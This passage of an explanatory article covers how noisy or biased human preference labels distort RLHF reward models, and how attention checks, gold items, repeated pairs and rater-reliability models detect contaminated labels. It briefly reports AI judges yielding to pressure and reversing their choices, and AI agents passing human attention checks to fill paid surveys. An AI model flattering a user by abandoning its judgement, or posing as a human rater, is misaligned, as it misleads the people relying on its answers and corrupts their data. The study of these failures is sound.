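Position on the screen affects the model less directly, because a reward model scores one answer at a time, without information about where it appeared. Randomly swapping the answers' sides prevents a consistent bias, but if a company always shows its new model's answers on the left, careless clicks on the left favour the new model. The reward model will then score answers higher for whatever features set the new model's answers apart, such as headings or a friendly opening.

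Training a chatbot against these scores exaggerates the bias. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the formula for the ideal end point of RLHF in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. Training multiplies the chance of each answer by exp(score/β), then rescales the chances to add up to one. Here β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to write the long answer and the short one, then with a score gap of 0.41 and a β of 0.5, it will end up writing the long one 69% of the time. With a β of 0.1, it will do so 98% of the time, although only 60% of the labels favoured length. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also warns that reward models tend to memorize wrong labels and that the next stage of training amplifies the errors.

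### Experiments with swapped labels

Wu (*Aligning to Illusions*, 2026) trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers. Before training, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10% to 50% of the pairs. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average gap between the two answers' scores halved when about 16% of labels were wrong. For a model with 2 billion, it halved at about 33%. By the arithmetic above, that is like having 33% of raters guess in the first case and 65% in the second.

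The damage barely showed in the reward model's accuracy, the usual quality check, which measures how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that people chose. With 10% of labels swapped, the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% swapped it fell by 4.5. We would expect this from the formula for guessing, since random error shrinks the gaps but mostly preserves the order. Yet with 10% swapped, the model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels.

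Wu also swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps and, separately, on the 30% with the largest. Swapping the close pairs changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random (44%). Swapping the clear pairs changed only 23%. Careless raters would do less harm to close pairs than this, because guessing reverses only half of the labels and Wu reversed all of them. But the result suggests that the same number of errors can do much more damage if they fall on close comparisons.

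Random errors also made the small model rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% swapped. Random swaps don't favour long answers, so the simple formula can't explain this. Perhaps the model relied more on length as the evidence about quality grew weaker. Even with half the labels swapped, which leaves no information about what people prefer, longer answers tended to score higher. That tendency must have come from the model or the training procedure.

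To see how this would affect a chatbot, Wu used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. Judged by a reward model trained on the original labels, the model trained with half of the labels swapped picked answers no better than random ones. But the scores it gave its own picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

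Wang and colleagues measured the effect on the answers themselves. In some tests, a reward model picked the best of 20 answers. In others, they trained a chatbot directly on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). GPT-5 then judged how often the resulting answers beat ordinary ones from the starting model. The table shows their results for chatbot dialogue.

| Model and method | Original labels | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
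|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, reward model | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |

Flipping 20% of the labels reduced performance by 2 to 8 percentage points, and flipping 40% reduced it by 10 to 20. In the worst case, the answers the reward model picked usually lost to the ones the chatbot would have given without it.

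An older study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), found a similar pattern. When the flip rate was below 30%, raising it by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Three kinds of error did about equal harm at the same rate, but none was biased toward a feature such as length, so this result does not show that directional error is equally harmless at low rates.

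Real data is hard to place on this scale. Gao and colleagues put the flip rate in commonly used preference data at 20% to 40%. For HH-RLHF alone, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates 39%, while Wu estimates 10% to 15%. Wu starts from the dataset's annotators and researchers agreeing on about 63% of pairs. If the researchers were always right, 37% of the labels would be wrong. If both groups made independent mistakes equally often, the figure would be about 25%. If some disagreements reflected different tastes, it would be lower still. The experiments added their errors to whatever errors the data already contained.

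### Whether raters notice a swapped choice

The formulas assume that a careful rater has a definite preference to report. Wu tested this with a method that psychologists first used on choices between photographs of faces. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, a new page showed the answer they had picked and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, without any notice of the swap.

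Participants failed to point out the swap 91% of the time, and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% figure does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because participants chose before the swap and then saw only one answer, so they could not compare the two again. In about a third of the swapped cases, their explanations matched their original choice, which suggests they remembered something about it. Some may also have noticed the swap without mentioning it, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps during or after the task. The experiment gives better evidence about explanations than about choices. An interface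 that asks for a reason after each click, as Yupp's did, may collect a sensible reason for a choice the rater never made.

Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is close to chance. The low agreement could come from carelessness, different tastes or weak preferences, and this experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

Wu also tested 15 AI models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. When Wu calmly told them that they had chosen the other answer, nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the claim 4% to 33% of the time. Some of the objections depended on the model being able to reread its own reasons. Without those reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Open pressure was far more effective. When Wu said the other answer was much better and asked for a reconsideration, the median model among the 13 with usable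 results switched 91% of the time. Replacing people with AI judges therefore does not guarantee stable preferences, although a judge that labels pairs without a conversation would not face this pressure.

### Training methods that allow for wrong labels

If developers know the flip rate f, they can undo random error:

corrected share = (observed share − f)/(1 − 2f)

In the first example, 20% of raters guessed, so f is 0.10, and the correction turns the observed 0.66 into 0.56/0.80 = 0.70, the true figure. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds this correction into training. For each pair, the method increases the usual penalty slightly and subtracts a fraction of the penalty for the opposite label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the formula fails at a flip rate of 50%, because the labels then contain no information.

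The correction depends on an accurate estimate of f. If developers assume a flip rate of 30% when it is really 10%, the formula turns 66% into 90%, which greatly exaggerates the preference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* considers a flip rate of 5% to 20% enough for most real data, but Gao and colleagues' estimates start at 20%.

Wang and colleagues designed a method that needs only an upper limit on the share of labels that are flipped. It largely ignores labels that strongly contradict what the reward model has already learned. With 40% of labels flipped, it raised the Qwen reward model's win rate on dialogue from 43.9% to 58.2%. But the theory behind it assumes that every pair has one answer that is truly preferred, so the method treats sincere disagreement as error. If 70 of 100 careful raters prefer A, the reward model learns that 83% do when developers set the limit at 20%,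 and that everyone does when they set it at 30% or more.

These methods also assume that errors fall evenly on both answers. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that errors favouring one position in the pair can be equivalent to even ones, since the order of the answers is arbitrary. But a bias towards length favours the longer answer in either position. Suppose that 55% of careful raters prefer the short answer, while 20% of all raters automatically pick the long one. The short answer then gets 44% of the labels. Correcting for a flip rate of 10% lowers this to 42.5%, further from the careful raters' 55%.

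Developers also cannot assume that most labels are right. In two datasets of human preferences about a simulated robot task, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that 55% and 60% of the labels contradicted the task's true reward. The labelers may have been careless, or they may have judged the robot by something other than the reward. Either way, a method that assumes fewer than half the labels are flipped would learn the wrong reward.

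*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how likely each rating is to be wrong, depending on the prompt and answer, instead of assuming a single error rate. The researchers tested the method on ratings of individual answers, similar to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, with simulated errors that were more common for some answers than others. They added no errors to 5% of the training data, which served as the trusted set.

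On one dataset, ordinary training gave an R² of −0.19, where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than predicting the average score for every answer. Correcting with a single error rate raised R² to 0.10, and estimating a separate rate for each rating raised it to 0.34. Better reward models also led to safer chatbots. On HarmBench, a safety test, a chatbot scored 0.67 with ordinary training and 0.79 with the new method.

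The method depends on the trusted labels being right. In the experiment, they came from the original dataset, which the researchers treated as correct. A company would have to pay experts to supply them, and if the experts also favour long answers, the correction will keep that bias.

### No study compares engaging and plain interfaces directly

No published study appears to have compared reward models trained on labels from an engaging interface with reward models trained on labels from a plain one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closest with their driving-game experiments, but they did not try to make the task more fun. Kern and colleagues compared two screen layouts, but only for labelling tweets. Zhou's game had no plain version to compare it with.

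In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested an interface that breaks answers into smaller parts to make them easier to compare. In a study with 160 people, it made their feedback 5% more accurate on average, but they took 18 seconds longer. The aim was to reduce mental effort, so this study doesn't test engagement either.

Without a direct comparison, developers can't assume that an interface with fewer careless raters will produce a better reward model. Suppose that 55% of careful raters prefer answer A. On a plain page, 30% of raters guess at random, and A gets 53.5% of the labels. A more entertaining page cuts guessing to 10%, but another 10% of raters now automatically pick the funnier answer, B. Although the share of careless raters has fallen from 30% to 20%, A now gets only 49% of the labels.

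## Attention checks and what they miss

Developers can add attention checks to a rating task and discard the labels of anyone who fails. Psychologists do this routinely. Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues report in *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (2025) that 42% of the articles in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2019 excluded people who had failed a check. But a check only measures whether a rater read one item at one moment, and a rater who passes may still judge the other items carelessly.

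### What each kind of check tests

Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) introduced the best-known kind of attention check in *Instructional manipulation checks*. An instructional manipulation check looks like an ordinary question, but its instructions tell people to ignore the answer options. One version showed a list of sports and told people to click on the title of the page instead. These checks catch people who go straight to the options without reading the instructions.

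An instructed-answer check is shorter and more obvious. The survey places an item such as "please select 'Slightly disagree' below" among ordinary statements. Someone who skipped the opening instructions can still pass by reading the items.

An absurd statement also tests whether people read the items, but without telling them which answer to choose. In the psychology paper *Transdiagnostic mental health symptom dimensions predict use of flexible model-based inference*, researchers asked people whether they had single-handedly sailed around the world. The researchers excluded anyone who got an instructed answer wrong, but allowed one mistake on the absurd statements.

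A gold item tests whether people can do the task itself. On a page that compares chatbot answers, it might pair a sensible answer with one that replies to a different question. A rater has to look at both answers to choose reliably, so the check is closer to the work developers care about. As in Zhou's image game, though, passing doesn't show that a rater chose carefully between two good answers.

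### How many people a check misjudges

Suppose 20 of 100 raters are inattentive. An attention check catches 80% of them, but 10% of the attentive raters also fail it, perhaps because they misread a word or found the question confusing.

| Raters | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Inattentive | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| All | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The check removes 24 of the 100 raters, a third of them wrongly. Four inattentive raters remain among the 76 who pass, so the inattentive share falls from 20% to about 5%. In a more careful group, a larger share of the removals are mistakes. If only 50 of 1,000 raters are inattentive, the same check removes 40 of them along with 95 attentive people, so 70% of those removed were attentive.

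A second check helps only if developers decide what to do with raters who fail just one. If the two checks' errors are independent, removing anyone who fails either check would catch 96% of the inattentive raters but lose 19% of the attentive ones. Removing only those who fail both would lose just 1% of the attentive raters but miss 36% of the inattentive ones.

### Who fails

Failure rates depend heavily on the check. Martherus (2023), of the polling company Morning Consult, tested 12 checks on 10,000 American adults and found failure rates from under 1% to over 50%. In Oppenheimer and colleagues' studies, 14% to 46% of people failed the instructional manipulation check. In their three preliminary groups, students with no particular interest in psychology failed most often, at 28.7%. Among similar students with a supervisor in the room, 14.0% failed.

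Some groups also fail attention checks more often than others. In *Surviving the screens*, Blatte and Schaffner (2026) cite research in which young, Black, male and less educated Americans were more likely to fail, and a climate survey in which nearly 58% of people failed a check. Those who failed the climate survey's check differed from the rest in several attitudes. Oppenheimer and colleagues found no differences by age or gender, but they tested students, who are similar in age and education. In the experiments described earlier, people also failed more often when they were bored or the instructions were casually worded.

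Excluding people can therefore change whose opinions the data represents. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compared 919 people who met all of a study's criteria with 33 who repeatedly failed its checks. The two groups gave significantly different answers on eight of ten questionnaires, including those on anxiety, impulsivity and self-control. Some of these differences may not be real, though. Someone who clicks at random will report about half the symptoms on a list, which looks like a lot if most people have few.

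In the example with 100 raters, suppose 70% of the attentive raters prefer answer A and the inattentive raters guess. Before the check, A gets 66% of the labels. If the eight attentive people who fail are typical, A gets about 69% afterwards, which is closer to the true figure. But if all eight prefer B, A gets 76%, and the check has made the estimate worse. This is an extreme case, but a milder version could happen if, for example, the check is hard for people who speak English as a second language and they also prefer simpler answers.

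### Whether removing people improves the results

Lundmark and colleagues ran the largest relevant test of excluding respondents who fail attention checks. They analysed 66 online studies with about 194,000 respondents, 40% of whom failed a check. Each study repeated an experiment, so the researchers could see whether the experiment's effect became clearer without the people who failed.

Excluding people who failed attention checks raised the average effect only slightly, from 0.05 to 0.06. 57 of the 66 studies had statistically significant effects both before and after the exclusions, with two studies gaining significance and two losing it. In 22 studies, the expected effect was significant even among only the people who failed, so they were not all answering at random. Excluding them removed 40% of the data, including many informative answers.

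The gap in effect size between respondents who passed and those who failed depended on the kind of check. For a question about the experiment itself, such as whether the respondent had read about sending an invitation or receiving one from a friend, the effect was 0.08 larger among those who passed. For a check that simply told respondents which answer to give, it was 0.04 larger, and for an instructional manipulation check there was no gap. Different studies may have used different checks, so some of this variation could reflect the experiments rather than the checks.

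Oppenheimer and colleagues had better results with their own check. They asked people what they would pay for a soda on a beach, changing only a few words to say whether it came from a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store. People who passed the check offered $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's. Those who failed showed no significant difference, and their answers varied so much that they hid the effect in the full sample. The check and the experiment both depended on people noticing a few words, which may explain why the check worked here but not in Lundmark and colleagues' data.

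Research on repeated choices, which are closer to a rating session, also supports checks that resemble the task. In *Attention! Do We Really Need Attention Checks?*, Roth and Yakobi studied 1,519 people who made a long series of choices and found that those who failed a simple check behaved differently from the first choice onwards. CloudResearch's *Ensuring Data Quality in Online Experiments*, which draws on Roth's work, recommends asking people about the task, such as what range of payoffs they had seen. A rating site could ask which of the two answers had mentioned a particular fact.

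### Inattentive people who pass

Blatte and Schaffner looked for inattentive people in the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. The polling firm had already removed people who rushed, skipped too many questions, gave too many identical answers or wrote nonsense. In the same set of questions, the survey asked whether people supported always allowing abortion as a matter of choice and whether they supported making it illegal in all circumstances. It also asked about both increasing and decreasing the number of police.

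Depending on the year, 4% to 6% of people supported both halves of a contradictory pair, and about 2% did so for both pairs. The true share of inattentive people is probably higher, because someone who answers at random will support both halves only a quarter of the time. Blatte and Schaffner also cite an earlier study in which 84% of "bogus" respondents, such as people who approved of everything, passed ordinary attention checks.

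Respondents who contradicted themselves had almost no effect on the overall results, but they had a large effect on the results for small groups. Of the 839 people who said they were transgender, 29% had contradicted themselves at least once, and some of these had probably ticked "yes" by accident. Biden led Trump by 59 points among all the transgender respondents who reported voting, and by 69 points without those who had contradicted themselves.

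Developers who want expert opinions could have the same problem. Suppose a site asks 1,000 raters whether they are doctors. Twenty careful raters truthfully say yes, but 40 others click at random, and about 20 of those also say yes. About half of the people the site counts as doctors would then be raters who clicked at random, even though only 4% of all raters did so.

Using several checks doesn't fully solve this, because different checks catch different people. *Within-Subjects Attention Check Study* gave 543 students five checks, four of them from Perfecto and O'Donnell's *The Use and Usefulness of Attention Checks in Behavioral Research* (2025). Of the students, 17% failed the instructional manipulation check, while only 1% failed an instructed-answer check. Another 20% failed a reading question in which a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase "because it's too small" and students had to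 identify what was too small.

Students who failed the instructional manipulation check were no more likely than the others to fail the reading question about the trophy (16% against 20%). If both checks measured the same lasting tendency to be careless, students who failed the first should have failed the second much more often. Distracting or harder tasks raised the failure rate on each check by less than four percentage points, which could be chance. So at least one check must depend largely on something else, such as a momentary lapse or, for the reading question, a mistake about what "it" refers to.

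*A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) makes a similar point about an older experiment in which results on four checks were only modestly correlated. Counting how many checks each person passed does not remove the error in the individual checks, and the people who pass may not be typical of attentive people. Morning Consult likewise found that, for most of its checks, people who passed a given check still responded slightly less to an experiment than earlier studies would predict.

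### Practice, lapses and side effects

Experienced online workers may have seen the same checks many times. An instructional manipulation check often has an unusually long introduction to an easy question, and a question with an instructed answer tends to include words such as "please select". A worker who could lose pay for failing has a reason to look out for these signs and skim everything else.

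The evidence that practice helps workers spot attention checks is fairly weak. In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, a study of Mechanical Turk workers, 98.8% of the standard sample passed the clearest check that told them which answer to choose, compared with 95.7% of inexperienced workers. About a fifth of each group missed at least one of four checks. The small difference on the clearest check could come from practice, but experienced workers may also be more careful, since careless ones are more likely to have lost access to work.

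Attention also varies within a session. In an experiment, the polling company YouGov found that people were more likely to pass a check when it came later in the survey, and concluded that attention "waxes and wanes". People may have become more careful, or the least careful may have already left. The election survey is consistent with either explanation, because most people who contradicted themselves did so on only one of the two topics. A rater who passes a check before the first comparison may have stopped reading by the fiftieth, so passing one check at the start is weak evidence of attention throughout a long session.

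A check can also change how people answer. After a trick question, raters might read more carefully, or become suspicious and look for more tricks. In two studies with 816 people, Kung et al. (2018) found that neither questions that told people which answer to choose nor an instructional manipulation check changed how they answered rating scales. Hauser et al. (2016) similarly found that an instructional manipulation check did not change well-known effects of question context in surveys, although experiments with reasoning tasks had found that such checks could change how people think. Comparing two chatbot answers involves some reasoning, so the survey results may not carry over. A rater who has fallen for a trick might start looking for factual errors and care less about tone.

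In their second study, Oppenheimer and colleagues used a check to change behaviour by making people who failed try again until they passed. Fifty of 144 people failed at first, and 35 of them passed on the second attempt. Afterwards, they offered more for the resort's soda than for the store's ($3.23 against $2.13), as did the people who had passed immediately. The study had no randomly chosen group that failed and continued without a second try, but the contrast with the first study suggests that many of these people could answer carefully once they read the question.

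Prompts don't always make people answer more carefully. When Blatte and Schaffner pointed out a contradiction about police spending and asked people whether they had meant it, 47% said no. Yet 33% of those who got the prompt contradicted themselves again on abortion, compared with 35% of those who got no prompt. The participants had already passed the polling firm's screening, so they may have been harder to influence. The prompt also let them continue whatever they answered, whereas Oppenheimer and colleagues made people read the instructions properly before continuing.

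### AI-written answers

Researchers who use attention checks assume that whoever reads the question is the person whose opinion they want. AI models process every word, so they can pass these checks easily. In a 2025 study by Westwood, cited in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026), an AI respondent passed nearly all of the standard checks.

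*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents, programs that can complete a survey in a web browser without help. Each agent took the same survey 40 times. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. The agents' written answers differed from people's much more clearly than their ratings or completion times did. The experiment ran in early 2026, and the agents have improved since.

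By current estimates, such agents are still a small share of respondents on most survey platforms. Researchers had attributed this partly to the cost of running agents, since surveys pay little, but Rilla and colleagues found that some agents now complete a survey for a few cents or only the price of electricity. A site that pays per rating could therefore attract people who run agents for profit, even if each rating earns very little.

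Some people also use a chatbot to write part of their answers. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in the summer of 2025 about privacy and drones. They suspected AI use in 8% of responses to their basic survey on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, based mainly on pasted text and people's own admissions. Every participant had an approval rate above 98%, so a good record on a platform does not guarantee that someone will answer without AI. The researchers could not confirm who had used AI, and some people may have admitted to it by clicking carelessly.

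Only 67% of suspected AI users answered an ordinary comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though all the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. They suspect that people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. On a rating site, people could do the same, choosing a response carelessly and then using AI to write a polished explanation. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of people then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

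Labels from a fully automated rater harm preference data differently from guesses. An AI agent may read both answers, pass every gold item and label consistently, but its labels reflect the preferences of the underlying model. If many raters use the same model, their errors skew the data in the same direction, and the developer pays for human preferences but trains on those of another AI. A developer who wants AI judgments can get them more cheaply by running a known model directly.

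Written answers were the best way to tell agents from people, so a site that records only clicks lacks the most useful evidence. It could occasionally ask raters to explain their choices, but this would slow rating, and as models improve, their explanations will probably become harder to distinguish from people's. Rilla and colleagues also recommend stronger identity and account checks. These may suit a paid platform, but on an open voting site they would remove one of the main attractions, which is that people can vote without registering.

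### Checks for games and voting sites

Paid workers put up with attention checks because they want to get paid, but a visitor who came to try a new chatbot can leave. Oppenheimer and colleagues worried that careful people might feel insulted by a trick question, although none of their participants complained. Those participants were mostly students, many of whom received money or course credit. Some people also deliberately disobey checks they find controlling, which is one reason *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) left attention checks out of its study of human participants. No published experiment appears to have measured how many visitors a check drives away from a voting site.

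Gold items are probably the best fit for a game, because they can look like any other round and earn points. They need to be about as hard as the real comparisons and change often, or players will recognize or memorize them. A single gold item is a weak test, since half of the people who guess between two answers will get it right. If a site uses ten and requires at least eight correct answers, about 5% of guessers will pass, compared with 99% of raters who have a 95% chance of getting each item right.

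This works for players who stay for a hundred rounds but not for occasional visitors. Most Arena votes are the first in their session, so the site would rarely collect enough answers to gold items in one visit to judge the voter. It could still estimate how common carelessness is overall. If visitors choose the right answer on 90% of gold items, and careful visitors would get them all right, about 20% are guessing.

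Gold items are also difficult to use on Arena because visitors write their own prompts. To create one, the site would have to give someone a deliberately bad answer to a real question, which could mislead them and would make the service worse. A separate round with prepared questions would avoid this, but the people who choose to play it may be more careful than those who don't.

When a rater fails an attention check, a site can help them instead of removing them. *Examining Emailed Feedback as Boosters After a College Drinking Intervention* describes a long-running health study that needed to keep its participants. Anyone who fails a check sees a message that says their responses are important and asks them to read carefully, and they must correct the answer before continuing. In a game, the same message could appear as ordinary feedback after a wrong answer, like the feedback given to the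 players who learned to label lung scans.

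## Finding contaminated preference labels

Attention checks and gold items add questions that visitors to a game or voting site may not put up with. Developers can also search the ordinary labels for contaminated ones, which reflect inattention, rewards or the interface rather than a judgment of the answers. The main clues are which side a rater clicks on, how long they take, whether they make the same choice when they see the same comparison again, and how often they agree with other people. Each clue misses some careless raters and wrongly flags some careful ones.

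### Raters who favour one side

If a site randomly decides which answer goes on the left, a rater who judges the answers should choose the left one in about 50 of 100 comparisons. The standard error, which measures how much this count typically varies by chance, is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A rater with 70 left clicks is four standard errors above 50. Fewer than one careful rater in 10,000 would get a count that far from 50.

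The count also gives a rough estimate of how many labels are contaminated. A rater who automatically clicks left in 40 of 100 comparisons and judges the other 60 would end up with about 70 left clicks. More than half of this rater's labels may be sound, but the test can't show which ones.

A stricter test flags more of the careless raters, but also more of the careful ones. Flagging anyone who clicks the same side at least 60 times out of 100 will flag nearly 6% of careful raters. The test is also of little use for people who rate only a few pairs, because about a third of careful raters will choose the same side at least seven times in ten comparisons.

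Even a strong habit of clicking one side may be harmless. When a site has no "tie" button, a rater might read both answers, find them equally good and click left because they have to choose. But raters who flip a coin or always pick the longer answer will pass a check for this habit, because neither method favours a side.

An average across all raters can hide these habits. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second of two randomly ordered answers almost exactly 50% of the time. The result would be the same if half of them always chose the first answer and the other half always chose the second.

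An uneven average can be just as hard to interpret. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The annotators may have favoured the answer they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Randomly assigning the positions would have ruled out the second explanation.

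### Labels that come too fast

Reading two answers of 200 words each takes 96 seconds at 250 words a minute. A rater who clicks after eight seconds would have had to read 3,000 words a minute to finish both, so they almost certainly skipped most of the text. They may still have chosen correctly, for instance if one answer began with an obvious mistake.

No single minimum time suits every labeling task. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to compare two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. A one-minute minimum would be far too short for that task but far too long for comparing two one-line jokes.

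A fairer test compares each rater's time with their own times on texts of similar length, so that it doesn't penalize fast readers. *ResponseRank* (2025) groups response times this way for a different purpose, to estimate how strongly people prefer one answer. The time signal was weak, and its usefulness came largely from text length. Developers should therefore be cautious about interpreting small differences in speed.

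Slow labels are not necessarily better either. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to compare ten pairs of chatbot answers each. The screen blurred the text except where a person pointed the mouse, so the researchers could track what people read. People who reread an answer tended to agree more with other raters, while those who took a long time tended to agree less. Difficult comparisons probably explain much of the second result, because they take longer and leave more room for disagreement.

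The mouse data also showed that people were more likely to skip the later parts of answers. A rater can therefore spend a reasonable amount of time on a pair and still miss a mistake in the last paragraph. The researchers discarded the 1.9% of comparisons in which people had looked at fewer than a tenth of the words, but they warn that people may skip much of the text either because they are careless or because the choice is easy. Uncovering text with a mouse may also change how people read, so their habits could differ on ordinary rating pages.

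Raters can easily evade timing checks once they know about them. A person can leave the page open while doing something else, and an AI agent can wait before clicking.

### Showing the same pair twice

A site can show a rater the same pair of answers again later with the sides swapped. A rater who judges the answers should choose the same one both times. A rater who always clicks left will switch answers, and one who guesses will choose the same answer about half the time.

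Researchers already use this method on AI judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) describes a test of four judges on 1,200 pairs each. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. Random choices would match for 50%. The researchers also counted ties separately. A judge that calls a pair equal both times is consistent. If it calls the pair equal only once, it has changed its verdict without necessarily favouring a position. Developers could score people's repeated judgments the same way.

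A careful rater may answer differently when shown the same pair twice. If someone chooses answer A 75% of the time, and each choice is independent, their two answers will match only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). That is closer to the 50% expected from random guessing than to perfect consistency, even though the rater has a real preference for A. Repeating pairs with an obvious difference in quality is a better test of attention, while repeating close pairs helps measure how settled people's preferences are.

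Repeating a comparison also doesn't identify raters who follow a consistent shortcut. A rater who always picks the longer answer will choose the same one every time, however the site arranges the answers.

Raters who remember their first answer to a repeated item can look more consistent than they are. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and preferably showing them in different sessions. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At a rate of 5%, a rater needs about 300 labels to reach 15 repeats, so this works for paid annotators but not for people who only briefly try a chatbot. On a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

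People can be very consistent on some tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then later rated some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original, whereas random ratings would come that close only 52% of the time. But annotators can probably judge similarity more consistently than they can judge which of two answers is better, because they don't have to weigh qualities such as accuracy and tone against each other.

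### Estimating reliability from agreement

When several people label the same items, developers can estimate how reliable each person is without knowing the right answers. The best-known method is the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, which Jin, Carman and colleagues describe in detail. For each rater, it estimates a confusion matrix, a table of how likely they are to give each label to each kind of item. One rater's table might show that they label 90% of harmful answers as harmful, but also mislabel 30% of harmless answers as harmful.

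The calculation can start by treating the majority label as correct and estimating each rater's error rate. It then uses those error rates to work out which label is probably right for each item, giving more weight to accurate raters. It updates the error rates using the new labels and repeats the process until the results settle.

A simpler version gives each rater a single accuracy. For example, a rater with 90% accuracy might label an answer harmful while two raters with 60% accuracy label it harmless. The probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the answer is harmful and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is harmless. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the answer is four times as likely to be harmful as harmless, although a majority vote would call it harmless.

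Jin, Carman and colleagues warn that the method can't estimate the tables reliably when raters give only a few labels each. One solution is to pool labels from raters who make similar mistakes, so that each group has enough data.

Dawid–Skene also assumes that every item has one correct label, which doesn't suit a comparison between two good answers. A later method called CrowdBT, which *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes, combines the idea with the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that rater k reports preferring A to B is:

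h_k × P(A) + (1 − h_k) × P(B)

P(A) and P(B) are the chances of choosing A and B under the Bradley–Terry formula, and h_k is the rater's reliability, from 0 to 1. The table shows how often raters with different values of h_k would report preferring A.

| Reliability, h_k | If P(A) is 70% | If P(A) is 90% | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% | Follows the shared scores |
| 0.9 | 66% | 82% | Like guessing on 20% of pairs |
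| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | Pure guessing |
| 0 | 30% | 10% | Reverses the shared preference |

CrowdBT estimates the answers' scores and each rater's reliability, h_k, together. Labels from a rater with h_k near 0.5 have almost no effect on the scores. To keep the estimates stable when there are few comparisons, CrowdBT adds an imaginary answer that wins once and loses once against every real answer. Researchers still use the method. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares it with newer methods that also give less weight to raters whose choices look random.

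### How agreement can punish an honest minority

CrowdBT assumes that each answer has the same score for all raters, so it can't distinguish unusual taste from poor work. Suppose that, of 100 careful raters, 80 always prefer short answers and 20 always prefer long ones. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would estimate that 80% of people prefer the short answer. CrowdBT can fit the data better by giving the 80 a reliability near 1 and the 20 a reliability near 0. It then counts the minority's votes for long answers as further evidence for short ones. Apart from the effect of the imaginary item, the final scores would imply that almost everyone prefers short answers.

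The model can even rate careless raters as more reliable than careful ones. If 30 of 100 raters always pick the longer answer without reading, and the other 70 judge carefully but split evenly because the answers are equally good, the longer answers get 65% of the votes. Because the 30 always agree with one another, the model rates them as highly reliable and treats the careful raters' votes as near-random guesses. It would then estimate that reliable raters nearly always prefer the longer answer.

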